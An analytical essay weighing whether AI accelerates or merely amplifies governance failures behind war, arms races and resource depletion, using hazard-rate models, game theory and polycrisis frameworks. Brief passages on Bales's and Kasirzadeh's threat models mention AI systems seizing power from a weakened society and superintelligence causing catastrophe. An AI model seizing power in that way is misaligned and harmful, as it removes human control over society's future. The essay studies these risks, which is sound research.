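# Does AI speed up the governance failures behind geopolitical and resource risk, or only amplify existing trends?

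## The claim that AI speeds up governance failure, and its rival

Both sides of the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) and governance failure agree that governments and markets have often failed to restrain war, arms races and the overuse of natural resources. One side holds that competition to build AI makes restraint even harder and leaves less time to act, while the other holds that AI adds modestly to trends that began long before it.

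In this debate, a governance failure occurs when governments, firms or international bodies do not prevent a harm they could have foreseen and avoided together. Geopolitical risk is the danger of war, coercion or a breakdown of cooperation between states. Resource risk is the danger that demand for energy, water, minerals or other scarce inputs causes shortage, conflict or lasting environmental damage.

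The case for acceleration appears almost in full in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a podcast from May 2023 (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023). Over more than three hours, the two discuss how AI affects war, resource depletion and climate change. Nate Hagens, the host, left a career in finance to study energy and the economy. Daniel Schmachtenberger helped found the Consilience Project, which tries to improve public reasoning, and he writes and speaks mostly about catastrophic risks. He focuses on how the risks are connected, and says in the conversation that he is not an AI expert.

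### The superorganism and the turbo button

Hagens came to the conversation with a theory of the world economy, which *Economics for the future* (Hagens, 2020) describes as a "superorganism", biologists' word for colonies such as ant nests, whose members together produce behaviour that none of them directs. His account begins about 11,000 years ago, when a warmer and steadier climate allowed people to farm. Farmers grew more food than they needed, the surplus fed specialists and rulers, and societies that organised around surplus outcompeted those that did not. Fossil fuels later enlarged the surplus enormously, and people now count it in money instead of grain. Hagens argues that the economy's need for growth now shapes individuals in turn, influencing what they work at and what they want.

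In the podcast he adds a financial mechanism. Commercial banks create money when they lend, but they do not create the interest that borrowers owe, so the economy has to grow for borrowers to pay it. That step is open to doubt, since banks pay out much of the interest they collect as wages and dividends, and borrowers can earn it back. Hagens calls the superorganism mindless, meaning that the economy has no intentions of its own. Billions of people follow incentives that reward growth, and nobody oversees the overall result.

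He suggests that AI would be like pressing the turbo button in a video game such as *Super Mario*, which makes the same game run faster. He worries less about the electricity and cooling water that AI systems consume than about the extra consumption they cause everywhere else. Schmachtenberger gives the example of a mineral deposit that is slightly too expensive to mine until AI makes extraction cheaper, and a company then digs it up. Both men call this the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency raises the total use of a resource. It is the extreme case of the rebound effect, in which extra use cancels some of the savings from greater efficiency.

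### Narrow goals and the plough

Schmachtenberger traces the trouble to a cause more basic than growth, the pursuit of narrow goals. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he thinks people have become very good at achieving ones that benefit a few people, for a short time, by a handful of measures. Anything those measures leave out can be harmed, even if nobody intends it. He imagines an agency whose task is to end hunger, and whose budget and leadership depend on how many people it feeds. Fertilisers and pesticides raise that number, but they also exhaust topsoil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea, none of which counts against the agency. Officials who took the wider damage into account would feed fewer people and lose their jobs.

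Schmachtenberger calls what is missing "wisdom." In this debate, the word means the ability to choose goals that consider everyone affected and the long term, as opposed to skill at reaching a given goal. He adds that no definition of wisdom is worth anything unless it includes restraint, but this makes every race unwise by definition. If the question is whether competition drives out restraint, it is better to define wisdom and restraint separately and to allow that a wise government might sometimes decide to build.

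Schmachtenberger uses a story about the plough to explain why people with wider goals don't prevail. One people learns to yoke oxen, which means castrating the animals and whipping them through the fields all day. A neighbouring people believes in the spirit of the buffalo. They hunt buffalo but protect the young, and they refuse the plough because treating an animal that way would violate their belief. The ploughing people harvest far more calories, their population grows, and they survive hard seasons that their neighbours do not. When the two compete, the neighbours lose. Schmachtenberger says such a technology becomes "obligate", meaning that anyone who wants to survive the rivalry must adopt it or something comparable.

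Schmachtenberger offers the story as a thought experiment and says that events did not go exactly this way anywhere, so it is not evidence about the history of farming. It does show what the conclusion assumes. The technology must give the kind of advantage that decides contests between groups, the groups must meet as rivals, and nothing can bind them both to abstain. Schmachtenberger thinks people can change only the last condition. He sees the Sabbath as an example. Without it, he argues, some people would work seven days a week, get ahead, and force everyone else to follow, but a strict law that applies to everyone removes the advantage. He is dismissive of refusing alone, which he thinks gives up any influence over the future.

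Schmachtenberger calls the whole predicament the metacrisis, meaning that many global crises share underlying causes, chiefly failures of coordination. (A polycrisis, by contrast, is a set of crises that interact, whatever their causes.) The overview essay *Metacrisis* identifies what may be the first use of the word in this broad sense, in a 2011 paper by Lane and van der Leeuw, who blamed the financial, energy and climate crises on the way societies organise innovation. Later writers disagreed about the causes. Zak Stein, a philosopher of education, points to how one generation passes its culture to the next. Schmachtenberger emphasises bad economic incentives and multipolar traps, in which competitors all do something that harms the whole group because any who abstain lose out.

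Schmachtenberger accepts that an AI system beyond human control would be one more catastrophic risk on the list, but his main point is that AI in human hands is "an accelerant to all of them". The other tools all come from the kind of problem-solving that AI performs, so AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, can help its owner design a virus or a better drone. It can also help with mining, propaganda and the design of better AI chips.

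### The argument in five premises

Neither man sets the argument out in steps. It needs five premises.

1. Many geopolitical and resource dangers persist because governance fails.
2. AI confers an advantage, so rivals feel bound to build it.
3. This competition prevents firms, wealthy owners and states from exercising restraint, that is, from choosing not to build, deploy or use a capability, or to do so later, because of its dangers.
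4. AI speeds up conflict, extraction and decision-making faster than institutions adapt.
5. AI does not improve governance by as much.

The plough carries the reasoning for premise 2. For premise 3 Schmachtenberger adds an observation about who gets ahead. People who dwell on the opportunities of a new technology reach the market first, and their early revenue pays for lobbying. People who begin with the dangers either decide not to build, and so gain no influence, or spend their money on safety and arrive late. Limited liability makes matters worse, because the company pays the fine while the people who took the decision keep their gains. His example is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit concerned with safety and ended up racing its competitors. (He overstates the case by calling it a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, which it was not.)

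Premises 1 to 3 alone do not show that AI speeds up governance failure. If they were true but legislatures and treaty bodies kept pace with AI, the result would be another arms race with familiar dangers. Premise 4 adds the claim about speed. The argument also needs premise 5 because the people who govern can use AI too, as Schmachtenberger acknowledges. He expects AI to help with cancer research, batteries and fusion power, and he thinks computing could support better ways of making collective decisions. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* mentions Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy among his examples. He is pessimistic because the companies that now deploy AI must maximise profit and the states that deploy it are military rivals. He says he would be an optimist if those institutions changed. Premise 5 therefore compares two uses of AI, and whether it is true could change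 from one decade to the next.

Schmachtenberger would not count more effective enforcement alone as better governance. A single authority with AI surveillance might well be able to stop a race, but he would not welcome it, because he fears tyranny under one coordinating power as well as catastrophe when nobody coordinates. He hopes for a third outcome, which he can describe only in outline.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and former team lead at the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion without relying on Hagens's theory of growth. In an interview with Wilbin (2025), he argued that humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI system faithfully obeyed its operators, because economic and political pressures would push people aside. He put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, though this is a personal judgement.

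### The rival view

The rival view is that the governance failures are older than AI, and that AI is one more technology that spreads slowly through existing institutions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have defended the second claim under the name "normal technology". A hospital or an army that buys an AI system still has to rewrite its procedures, train its staff and settle who answers for mistakes, and regulators and rivals can respond in the meantime. If this is right, the pace of AI research matters much less than the pace at which organisations can change, which has never been fast.

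Hagens's own article is good evidence for the first claim. It reports that energy use, emissions and atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration all reached new records in 2018, after decades of warnings and agreements. He attributes this to evolved psychology, the pursuit of surplus, cheap fossil energy and credit. That explanation seemed complete to him before he brought in AI. At the end of the podcast, he apologises to Schmachtenberger for having long ranked AI below the limits to growth.

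Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, draws on a much longer record in *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), a history of societal collapse. ZME Science's *Self-termination is most likely* reports that he analysed more than 400 collapses over 5,000 years. According to El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now*, he traces the fragility of societies to concentrated wealth, arms races and surveillance. These are failures of restraint among rulers and rivals, and most of them happened long before computers existed. But ZME Science lists AI with climate change and nuclear war among the threats Kemp sees today, and his proposed reforms include regulating it. The historical record also can't show how much AI adds, because those earlier societies didn't have it.

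Both sides agree that the failures are old. Schmachtenberger says that people have hunted species to extinction, felled forests and ruined topsoil for thousands of years, and that feudal and communist societies did such damage as well as capitalist ones. He argues that industry changed the scale, since earlier societies could wreck only their own surroundings. If he is right, industry is a precedent for a technology turning an old, local failure into a fast, global one. The rival view's first claim, that the failures are old, therefore does little by itself to show that AI only amplifies existing trends. The rival view depends mostly on its second claim, that AI spreads slowly.

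As evidence against slow spread, Schmachtenberger cites ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in six weeks according to the show notes carried by Resilience (2023). But opening an account takes a minute, and a large number of accounts does not show that any ministry or factory has reorganised its work. High-speed financial trading, which he mentions in passing, is a better example, because he says a person without AI tools can no longer compete in it at all. AI may spread slowly through most offices and quickly through the few activities where speed decides who wins. Some of those activities, including weapons, are where the dangers lie, and an average rate of adoption could miss the rapid spread there.

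### Which dangers come from failed governance

Premise 1 has little to do with AI, but the other four premises depend on it. Schmachtenberger's version is too broad to test. He traces all human-caused problems to people being skilled at reaching goals but careless in choosing them, and any harm can be made to fit that description afterwards by naming someone the goal left out. The definition of governance failure is more useful because it excludes some harms. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, the cause is ignorance, and if no available outcome would have suited all the parties better, the cause is a real conflict of interest.

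Climate change easily meets the first condition, given the decades of warnings, and mostly meets the second. Hardly anyone wants a hotter planet, but a country that cuts its emissions alone bears the whole cost while other countries share the benefit. Schmachtenberger makes the same point about prices: a producer who paid the full cost of clean and renewable supply would lose every customer to competitors who did not, so no producer can pay it unless they all do. Some real conflict remains, because owners of oil and coal lose from a settlement unless others compensate them, and future generations cannot take part in the negotiations.

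Impatience complicates the case further. In an experiment that Hagens cites, people choosing a snack for the following week picked fruit over chocolate 75 per cent of the time, but when they chose for the same day, 70 per cent took the chocolate. A government that faithfully served such voters would neglect the future even without any failure of coordination between states. We can still call this a governance failure, because the choice for next week suggests that people would accept a rule that held them to it, but a treaty would not fix it.

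Conquest fits premise 1 much less well, although Schmachtenberger freely uses it as an example. He argues that Tibet fell to China because China had more power, not because Tibetans led worse lives, and he also mentions Alexander and Genghis Khan. In these cases the conqueror got what it wanted. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* describes resource wars as negative-sum, meaning that the two sides together lose more than they gain. The winner can still gain a lot, and so has no reason to accept peace unless the other side can offer as much as victory would bring. Stronger institutions might deter such an attacker, but an appeal to shared interests would not, because the two sides may have none on this point.

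Arms races are closer to climate change. Schmachtenberger says that one side's extra security reduces the other's, the other side responds, and both end up doing more than they wanted. Both could gain from a limit that each could verify, but a state cannot easily tell whether its rival is cheating, and no authority stands above the two of them. He points out that a government can forbid logging in a national forest and force companies to obey, while nobody has that power over the oceans or the atmosphere. This comparison is the best support for premise 1 in the conversation, because the temptation is roughly the same in each case and the governance differs. However, it is an illustration, and he offers no measurements of how forests and fisheries have fared under different rules.

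Ignorance is the hardest to classify. Schmachtenberger grants that some side effects of a technology are impossible to predict. But he also thinks that companies use this as an excuse, and make little effort to forecast harm because they keep the profits while others bear the losses. If a developer could have found a danger by looking, and no rule required it to look, its ignorance is itself a governance failure. Almost every harm looks easy to find in hindsight, so a fair test would be what a competent reviewer with no stake in the product would have reported before release, given what was known then.

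Premise 1 is therefore sound for pollution, the depletion of shared resources and arms races, but doubtful for wars that one side has good reason to expect to win. The word "many" in the premise is right, because neither man provides the evidence that "most" would need. What AI could change also depends on the cause of the failure. Where rivals could reach a bargain, AI can do damage by moving faster than the people who negotiate and enforce it. Where their interests clash, AI matters mainly through its effect on who would win, and faster institutions would not resolve the clash. Where the cause is honest ignorance, AI might reduce the danger if developers used it to look for side effects before they released a product.

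## The difference between accelerating a risk and amplifying it

AI could leave an existing danger, such as an arms race or a depleted fishery, unchanged, or it could worsen it in one of three ways. It could amplify the danger, making it larger by a roughly constant factor while it keeps growing at its old rate. It could accelerate the danger, either by raising that rate or by leaving people less time to respond. Or it could create a new interaction, in which dangers that used to be separate make each other worse. Someone who says only that AI makes war more likely could mean any of these three, and each needs different evidence.

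### Ten years and thirty years

Economists describe the danger of a catastrophe by its hazard rate, the chance that it strikes in a given month or year if it has not struck already. Adding up the hazards over a longer period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which accumulates to 0.12 over a year. The chance of catastrophe within the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. This is slightly less than 12 per cent because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

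Suppose now that the yearly hazard starts at a and grows at a constant rate g, so that h(t) = a·e^(gt). Over T years it accumulates to H = (a/g)(e^(gT) − 1). Amplifying the danger multiplies a, and accelerating it raises g. The figures below are invented.

| Effect of AI | Starting hazard (a) | Growth rate (g) | Chance of catastrophe in 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% a year | 2% | 5.4% | 18.6% |
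| Amplifies by a fifth | 0.6% a year | 2% | 6.4% | 21.9% |
| Accelerates | 0.5% a year | 5% | 6.3% | 29.4% |

After ten years, amplification and acceleration look similar, though amplification has done slightly more damage. Acceleration overtakes it after about eleven years. By year 30, the accelerated hazard is 2.2 per cent a year, twice the amplified hazard.

Waiting for catastrophes is a poor way to settle the dispute, even over the longer period. The probability of ten safe years is 93.6 per cent if AI amplifies the danger and 93.7 per cent if it accelerates it, so living through them provides almost no evidence either way. The probability of thirty safe years is 78 per cent under amplification and 71 per cent under acceleration, which would move an undecided observer only to odds of about 11 to 10 in favour of amplification. Anyone who wants an answer has to count lesser failures, which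 happen more often, or study the mechanisms by which AI would affect the risk.

Acceleration is amplification that repeats. Raising g from 2 to 5 per cent multiplies the hazard by about 1.03 every year, relative to what it would otherwise have been. The increase takes about six years to reach the fifth that amplification adds at once, and it keeps growing after that. The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI adds to the risk once or keeps adding to it. A technology that spread through the economy and then stopped improving might accelerate a danger for a while, then leave it larger than it would have been but growing at its old rate.

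Small differences in growth have large effects over long periods. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which some number of people or groups could each destroy it. If the median survival time is 600 years when that number stays constant, growth of 1 per cent a year in the number cuts the median to about 190 years. A single, permanent increase would have to more than triple the danger to shorten survival by as much.

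Steady exponential growth is an assumption, though, and other growth patterns lead to different conclusions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers "mounting" risk, which builds up as the economy grows. In one version, the hazard follows the logarithm of consumption, so it rises linearly while consumption grows exponentially. In another, the hazard has a ceiling. Faster growth makes the hazard approach that ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it, so the hazard ends up no higher than it would under slower growth.

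Danger could also arrive late and all at once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff, a burst of AI progress fed by AI's own research. With no pause, its baseline gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and puts three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. That implies a 71 per cent chance of reaching those three months without a catastrophe, and then a 65 per cent chance of one during them. These numbers come from a calibration and nobody has measured them, but if the danger did follow this pattern, a good early record would give little reassurance.

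### Faster change can lower the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that acceleration usually isn't bad for survival. In their simplest model the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and a society that advances faster spends less time at each level. In the invented example, the hazard takes 30 years to climb from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent a year at 2 per cent growth, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 18.6 per cent. At 5 per cent growth the same climb takes 12 years, and the chance is 7.9 per cent. If technology beyond that point makes the world safe, for example through better vaccines, faster growth gives the better chance of survival.

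If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed. The hazard in the invented example grows for ever, so the example is useful only for comparing limited periods. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to fall because richer societies will sacrifice more consumption for safety. The later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high.

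But their exceptions are close to what is disputed about AI. They accept that acceleration can raise total risk when policy fails badly enough, or when speed itself is dangerous. Their simplest result also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. In their counterexample, technology raises the hazard in proportion to (1 + t)^k, while safeguards that improve on a fixed schedule shrink it in proportion to (1 + t)^(−2). If k is below 1, the total hazard is finite and humanity may survive indefinitely. If technology alone speeds up enough to push k above 1, the chance of survival drops to zero.

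Premise 4 of the argument for acceleration, that AI outpaces institutions, amounts to the claim that the real world resembles this counterexample. I think this is the central disagreement. Faster progress could be harmless or even helpful if safeguards speed up along with AI, but it could be ruinous if they develop at the same pace however fast AI advances.

Gan adds a reason why slowing down does not automatically help. He separates state hazard, the danger of using a model of a given capability, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger one. State hazard accumulates every month, while step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Spreading the same advance over more months therefore adds state hazard without reducing step hazard. The extra time helps only if people use it to build protection, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month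 of safety research provides.

### The same danger with less time to respond

A risk can accelerate in the other sense without the danger itself growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis then involves the same missiles but lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

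If every process in history sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner, as the paper points out. Problems arise when some processes speed up more than others. An equivalent thought experiment is a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official schedules can also limit how quickly institutions respond. A key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' notice. However, a government can shorten a notice period far more easily than it can make diplomats think ten times faster.

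The World Economic Forum's *Complex risks in the changing world* (2024) calls the inability of governance to keep up with AI models the "pacing problem". Faster AI development causes this problem only when it leaves regulators less time than they need to act. A regulator that needs eight months can still act in time if its warning time falls from 24 months to 12, but it will always be too late if the warning time falls to six.

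### Small effects near a limit

The regulator's deadline is a threshold, and where there is a threshold, an effect can be marginal on average but decisive in a particular case. Suppose there are a hundred electricity grids, each of which fails when demand exceeds capacity. Ninety-seven run at 80 per cent of capacity and three at 97 per cent. If demand rises by 5 per cent, the three black out and the others keep running. Someone who averaged over all the grids would correctly report a small effect, even though the people served by those three had lost power.

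This weakens any argument that AI must be unimportant because its average effect is small. But a decisive contribution is not necessarily the main cause, since a heatwave that raised demand by the same amount would have caused the same blackouts. Almost any system that fails looks afterwards as if it had been near its limit, so anyone who expects AI to push institutions past their limits should say beforehand which ones are close, and how they know.

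### When harms interact

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales asks whether AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, without a single dramatic cause. He builds his model from three claims, which he labels HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE.

HARMS holds that AI will do damage in several ways worth considering separately, including cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, help with biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. It describes these divisions as partly a matter of convenience, since a category such as disinformation could be subdivided arbitrarily.

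INTERACTION is the claim that the harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales supports it with a general mechanism, in which some harms weaken society's capacity to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality could feed unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust money and staff, as Covid did in Britain, where health services had little spare capacity at the peaks. Rich people could pay to avoid the damage and lose interest in repairing it. Disinformation could prevent the public from agreeing on what has gone wrong. Bales could instead have argued pair by pair, for instance by showing how a cyberattack might release the knowledge needed to make a weapon.

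CATASTROPHE holds that the combined harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three routes to it and calls each speculative. Power could become concentrated in very few hands and stay there. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests or optimize for crude measures such as GDP. Or AI systems could seize power themselves, which would be easier in a society that the other harms had already weakened.

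He makes three assumptions about the coming decades without arguing for them. The first is that power will remain divided among many people and institutions. The second is that change will stay slow enough for people to engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. The third is that no AI agent will have insatiable goals that would lead it to conquer the world for resources. These assumptions exclude the fastest and strangest scenarios, which makes the model relevant to people who find those scenarios hard to believe. But he also assumes that AI will speed up social and technological change, so the model is not evidence that it will.

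Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate. He compares his work to that of NASA engineers, who ask how a mission could fail without trying to prove that it will. He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong, but concedes in his notes that interactions can also reduce harm. For example, a dramatic accident might persuade governments to regulate AI carefully, and AI inside public institutions might make the state more capable. The model is a good account of how AI could do more than amplify separate dangers, but it includes no estimate of how likely this is.

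One of Bales's notes bears on the difference between amplifying and accelerating a risk. Disinformation might damage the economy, the resulting unemployment might alienate people, and alienated people might believe more disinformation. Bales worries most about loops like this when the effect fades slowly, or not at all, from one round to the next. If each round adds half as much harm as the round before, the total levels off at twice the original harm, so the loop has only amplified it. If each round adds nine tenths as much, the total levels off at ten times the original. Harm grows without limit only if each round adds at least as much as the one before. A diagram of a loop therefore needs to include the strength of the links to show whether the harm will level off or keep growing.

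The same caution applies to competition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists races between developers and coordination failures among the "risk amplifiers" that make every AI risk more likely and more severe. Schmachtenberger describes the reverse effect, in which AI makes the other dangers worse. If both are right, competition and AI reinforce each other, but nobody appears to have measured how strongly.

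### Slow accumulation and sudden collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) raises a similar worry in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* but puts more weight on thresholds. She contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, political institutions and public trust until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse of society.

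Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have polluted public debate, household devices give criminals an easy way in, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that manipulation had already weakened, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A world without the earlier damage might have survived the same attack.

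Bales regards his account and Kasirzadeh's as complementary. Kasirzadeh describes in general terms how shocks spread through connected systems, then tells a story as a thought experiment. Bales's mechanisms are more concrete than her systems analysis and depend less on one imagined future. Both accounts treat governance failure as part of the harm AI does, as well as a reason dangers persist.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. That example supports the claim that shocks now travel further, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent, and societies did recover from Covid. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build better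 monitoring, including simulations and early-warning signals. This seems like good advice, but she leaves the level of the critical thresholds to other research, and her hypothesis is hard to test until somebody estimates them.

Her account is compatible with either side of the dispute. Damage that builds up at a steady rate will still eventually cross a threshold and cause a collapse that looks sudden to the people living through it. A sudden collapse would therefore not show that AI had accelerated anything.

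### The world with AI frozen in 2022

Each of the four effects is a difference between the actual world and one without the AI in question. A workable comparison is a world where AI stayed at its 2022 level, and companies kept the recommendation algorithms, face recognition and trading programs they had then. We can then ask which governance failures would remain in that world.

If AI had stopped advancing in 2022, many governance failures would clearly remain, since the obstacles to cutting emissions, protecting fisheries and limiting nuclear arsenals do not depend on newer AI. There would be no race to build more capable general-purpose models, and no harm that requires those models. Some of that rivalry might still have taken another form, since a government that fears falling behind can also spend its money on missiles. Someone who blames older recommendation algorithms for political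 division should choose a year before 2022, because otherwise the comparison treats that harm as something that would have happened anyway.

The existing trends were also changing. In late 2022 Thomas Homer-Dixon, who founded the Cascade Institute, a Canadian centre for research on global crises, co-wrote a newspaper article on the world's systemic risks. He and his co-author said that most of these risks were "both amplifying in severity and accelerating in rate", and suspected that they were also synchronising, so that many would become critical at about the same time. They blamed humanity's consumption and pollution and the much denser connections between economies and societies, and did not name AI as a cause.

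If they were right, a danger that grows faster after 2022 may only be continuing an earlier acceleration. Its growth should therefore be compared with a forecast from the earlier trend that includes any acceleration already under way. However, their evidence for acceleration was thin. They reported that hunger, displacement, authoritarian rule and conflict had all risen over ten years, and that average life expectancy had fallen from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.96 in 2021. A rise between two dates does not show acceleration, which requires comparing growth rates from at least two periods, and a fall during a pandemic is a poor guide to a trend. A few months earlier, Homer-Dixon, Renn and colleagues (2022), in *A call for an international research program on the risk of a global polycrisis*, had more cautiously asked which processes might be accelerating, amplifying and synchronising global risks.

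The comparison should also subtract the harm that whatever AI replaces would have caused. Bales makes this point about accidents, which also happen without AI. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian adds to total harm only if human drivers would have done less harm over the same journeys. He sees two ways AI could still make matters worse. It might be less reliable than what it replaces but so cheap that firms use it anyway, or it might fail less often but on a much larger scale, because it connects systems that used to fail separately.

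### Automated trading and older wars

Automated trading was already part of the 2022 background. Kasirzadeh notes that high-frequency trading is not new and that a small error can already set off a chain of automated responses. She thinks the new element might be more capable AI systems that react faster and to more signals, and whose interactions could destabilise markets. AI has amplified the danger if crashes become a fifth larger and then continue as before, but has accelerated it if the gap from the earlier trend widens every year. A crash that spreads because a cyberattack has also disabled the banks would be a new interaction.

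Judged by response time, trading supports the opposite conclusion. Even before 2022, trading programs were too fast for a human supervisor to intervene mid-trade, so making them faster doesn't further reduce the supervisor's ability to act. Exchanges responded by setting rules in advance that automatically halt trading when prices fall too far. These halts are a small example of governance keeping up with machines, but they work because prices are easy to measure and a single exchange can bind everyone who trades on it.

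With wars, too, we need to separate what started them from what has changed since. The full-scale war in Ukraine began before large language models came into wide use, and Homer-Dixon and his co-author were already worried that it might turn nuclear. Those models cannot have caused its outbreak, so the war still happens in the frozen world. They could still have changed its course by making attacks deadlier or by shortening the time between spotting a target and firing at it. That effect is hard to estimate because weapons supplies, mobilisation and tactics also changed. AI could help cause future wars if it rapidly shifts power between states, since such a shift can itself become a reason to fight.

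### What would favour each claim

The most direct test divides the number of failures by the number expected in the frozen world, and repeats this over several years. A ratio that stays flat above 1 favours amplification, one that keeps climbing favours acceleration, and one that stays close to 1 favours the view that AI makes no difference. In the invented example, the ratio stays at 1.2 under amplification, while under acceleration it is 1.09 after three years and 1.43 after twelve. The test needs common failures, because even a count of about a hundred a year varies by around ten through chance alone, which is half the increase that amplification produces in the example.

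Counts of AI incidents cannot by themselves show whether AI accelerates a risk or only amplifies it. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. That number would rise as more people used AI and reported problems, even if AI were safer than whatever it replaced. A better comparison would track the same kind of failure, with and without AI, in places that adopted AI early and places that adopted it late. If the gap between early and late adopters keeps widening after adoption has levelled off, acceleration becomes a more convincing explanation.

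To test the other sense of acceleration, researchers would need to measure both the time available to respond to a danger and the time needed. The time available runs from the first credible warning to the point at which harm becomes hard to prevent, and the time needed runs from the same warning to an effective response. If the time available shrinks faster than the time needed, the evidence favors acceleration, especially where little margin remains. If institutions shorten their procedures by as much, the evidence favors the view that AI only amplifies existing trends, even if the technology improves greatly.

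A pause in AI development would also be informative. According to Gan, a pause stops the danger of moving to stronger models, but not the danger from models already in use. If the growth of some harm soon fell back to its earlier rate, that would suggest new capabilities had been driving the faster growth. If the harm kept growing at the faster rate, the cause would more likely be the continuing spread of existing systems, or something other than AI.

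Interactions are the hardest to detect because they can look like acceleration. If two independent dangers each grow by 2 per cent a year, the chance that both strike in the same year grows by about 4 per cent, although neither has sped up. In a real interaction, failures coincide more often than their separate rates predict, or do more damage when they coincide. Investigators would also have to look for the helpful interactions that Bales mentions, in which one bad accident leads to a law that prevents several others.

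## Why competition is said to rule out restraint

Two premises of the argument for acceleration are that AI's advantages compel rivals to build it (premise 2) and that the resulting contest stops them from holding back (premise 3). Schmachtenberger's plough story makes both steps look unavoidable. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when each step is unavoidable.

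The standard model of a multipolar trap is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether competition over AI has this structure depends on the payoffs, which include the danger of the technology.

### A game for two firms

Suppose two firms each decide, once, whether to race or to restrain themselves. If both restrain, each earns 3. If one races alone, it earns 4 and its rival earns nothing. If both race, each earns 2. Each racer also adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs both firms D. The table gives one firm's expected payoff; all the numbers are invented.

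| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm restrains | 3 | 0 − 0.1D |
| Firm races | 4 − 0.1D | 2 − 0.2D |

Racing raises the firm's expected damage by 0.1D whether or not its rival races. The firm gains 1 from racing if its rival is restrained and 2 if its rival races, so racing leaves the firm better off only if D is below 10 in the first case and below 20 in the second.

When D is below 10, each firm does best by racing, whatever its rival does, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At D = 5, both race and get 1 each, though mutual restraint would give them 3 each. When D is above 20, restraint is always best, even if the rival races. Between 10 and 20, each firm does best by copying its rival, so mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts,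 but any one of them can leave and catch a hare.

In the middle range, restraint requires trust in the rival, though less as D rises. A firm that thinks its rival will race with probability p gains an average of 1 + p by racing and loses 0.1D. It therefore races if p is above 20 per cent when D = 12, but only if p is above 80 per cent when D = 18.

Whether the firms race depends on what they believe about the danger. Suppose one firm thinks it would lose 8 in a disaster and the other thinks it would lose 15. The first races regardless, and the second, knowing this, races too, although it would have held back if the first had shared its view. Overconfidence has a similar effect. A firm that believes it is more careful than its rival, and so thinks its own racing adds only 5 per cent to the danger, needs D to be twice as large before it holds back.

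D is also only the firm's own loss, which can be far smaller than the total damage. With limited liability, a disaster that does a thousand units of damage might lose a firm's owners only 8. The firms would then be in a real trap despite the scale of the disaster, and everyone outside the two firms would have good reason to change the payoffs, for instance with liability law or compulsory insurance.

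The two-firm game assumes that each racer adds its own danger. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), the danger depends instead on who wins. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, imagines a country that expects a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 per cent. But if its rival rushes, the country should rush too, because winning lowers the risk of extinction and gives it a better world if humanity survives. Giving extinction more weight doesn't change this, whereas in the two-firm game a large enough D always produces restraint.

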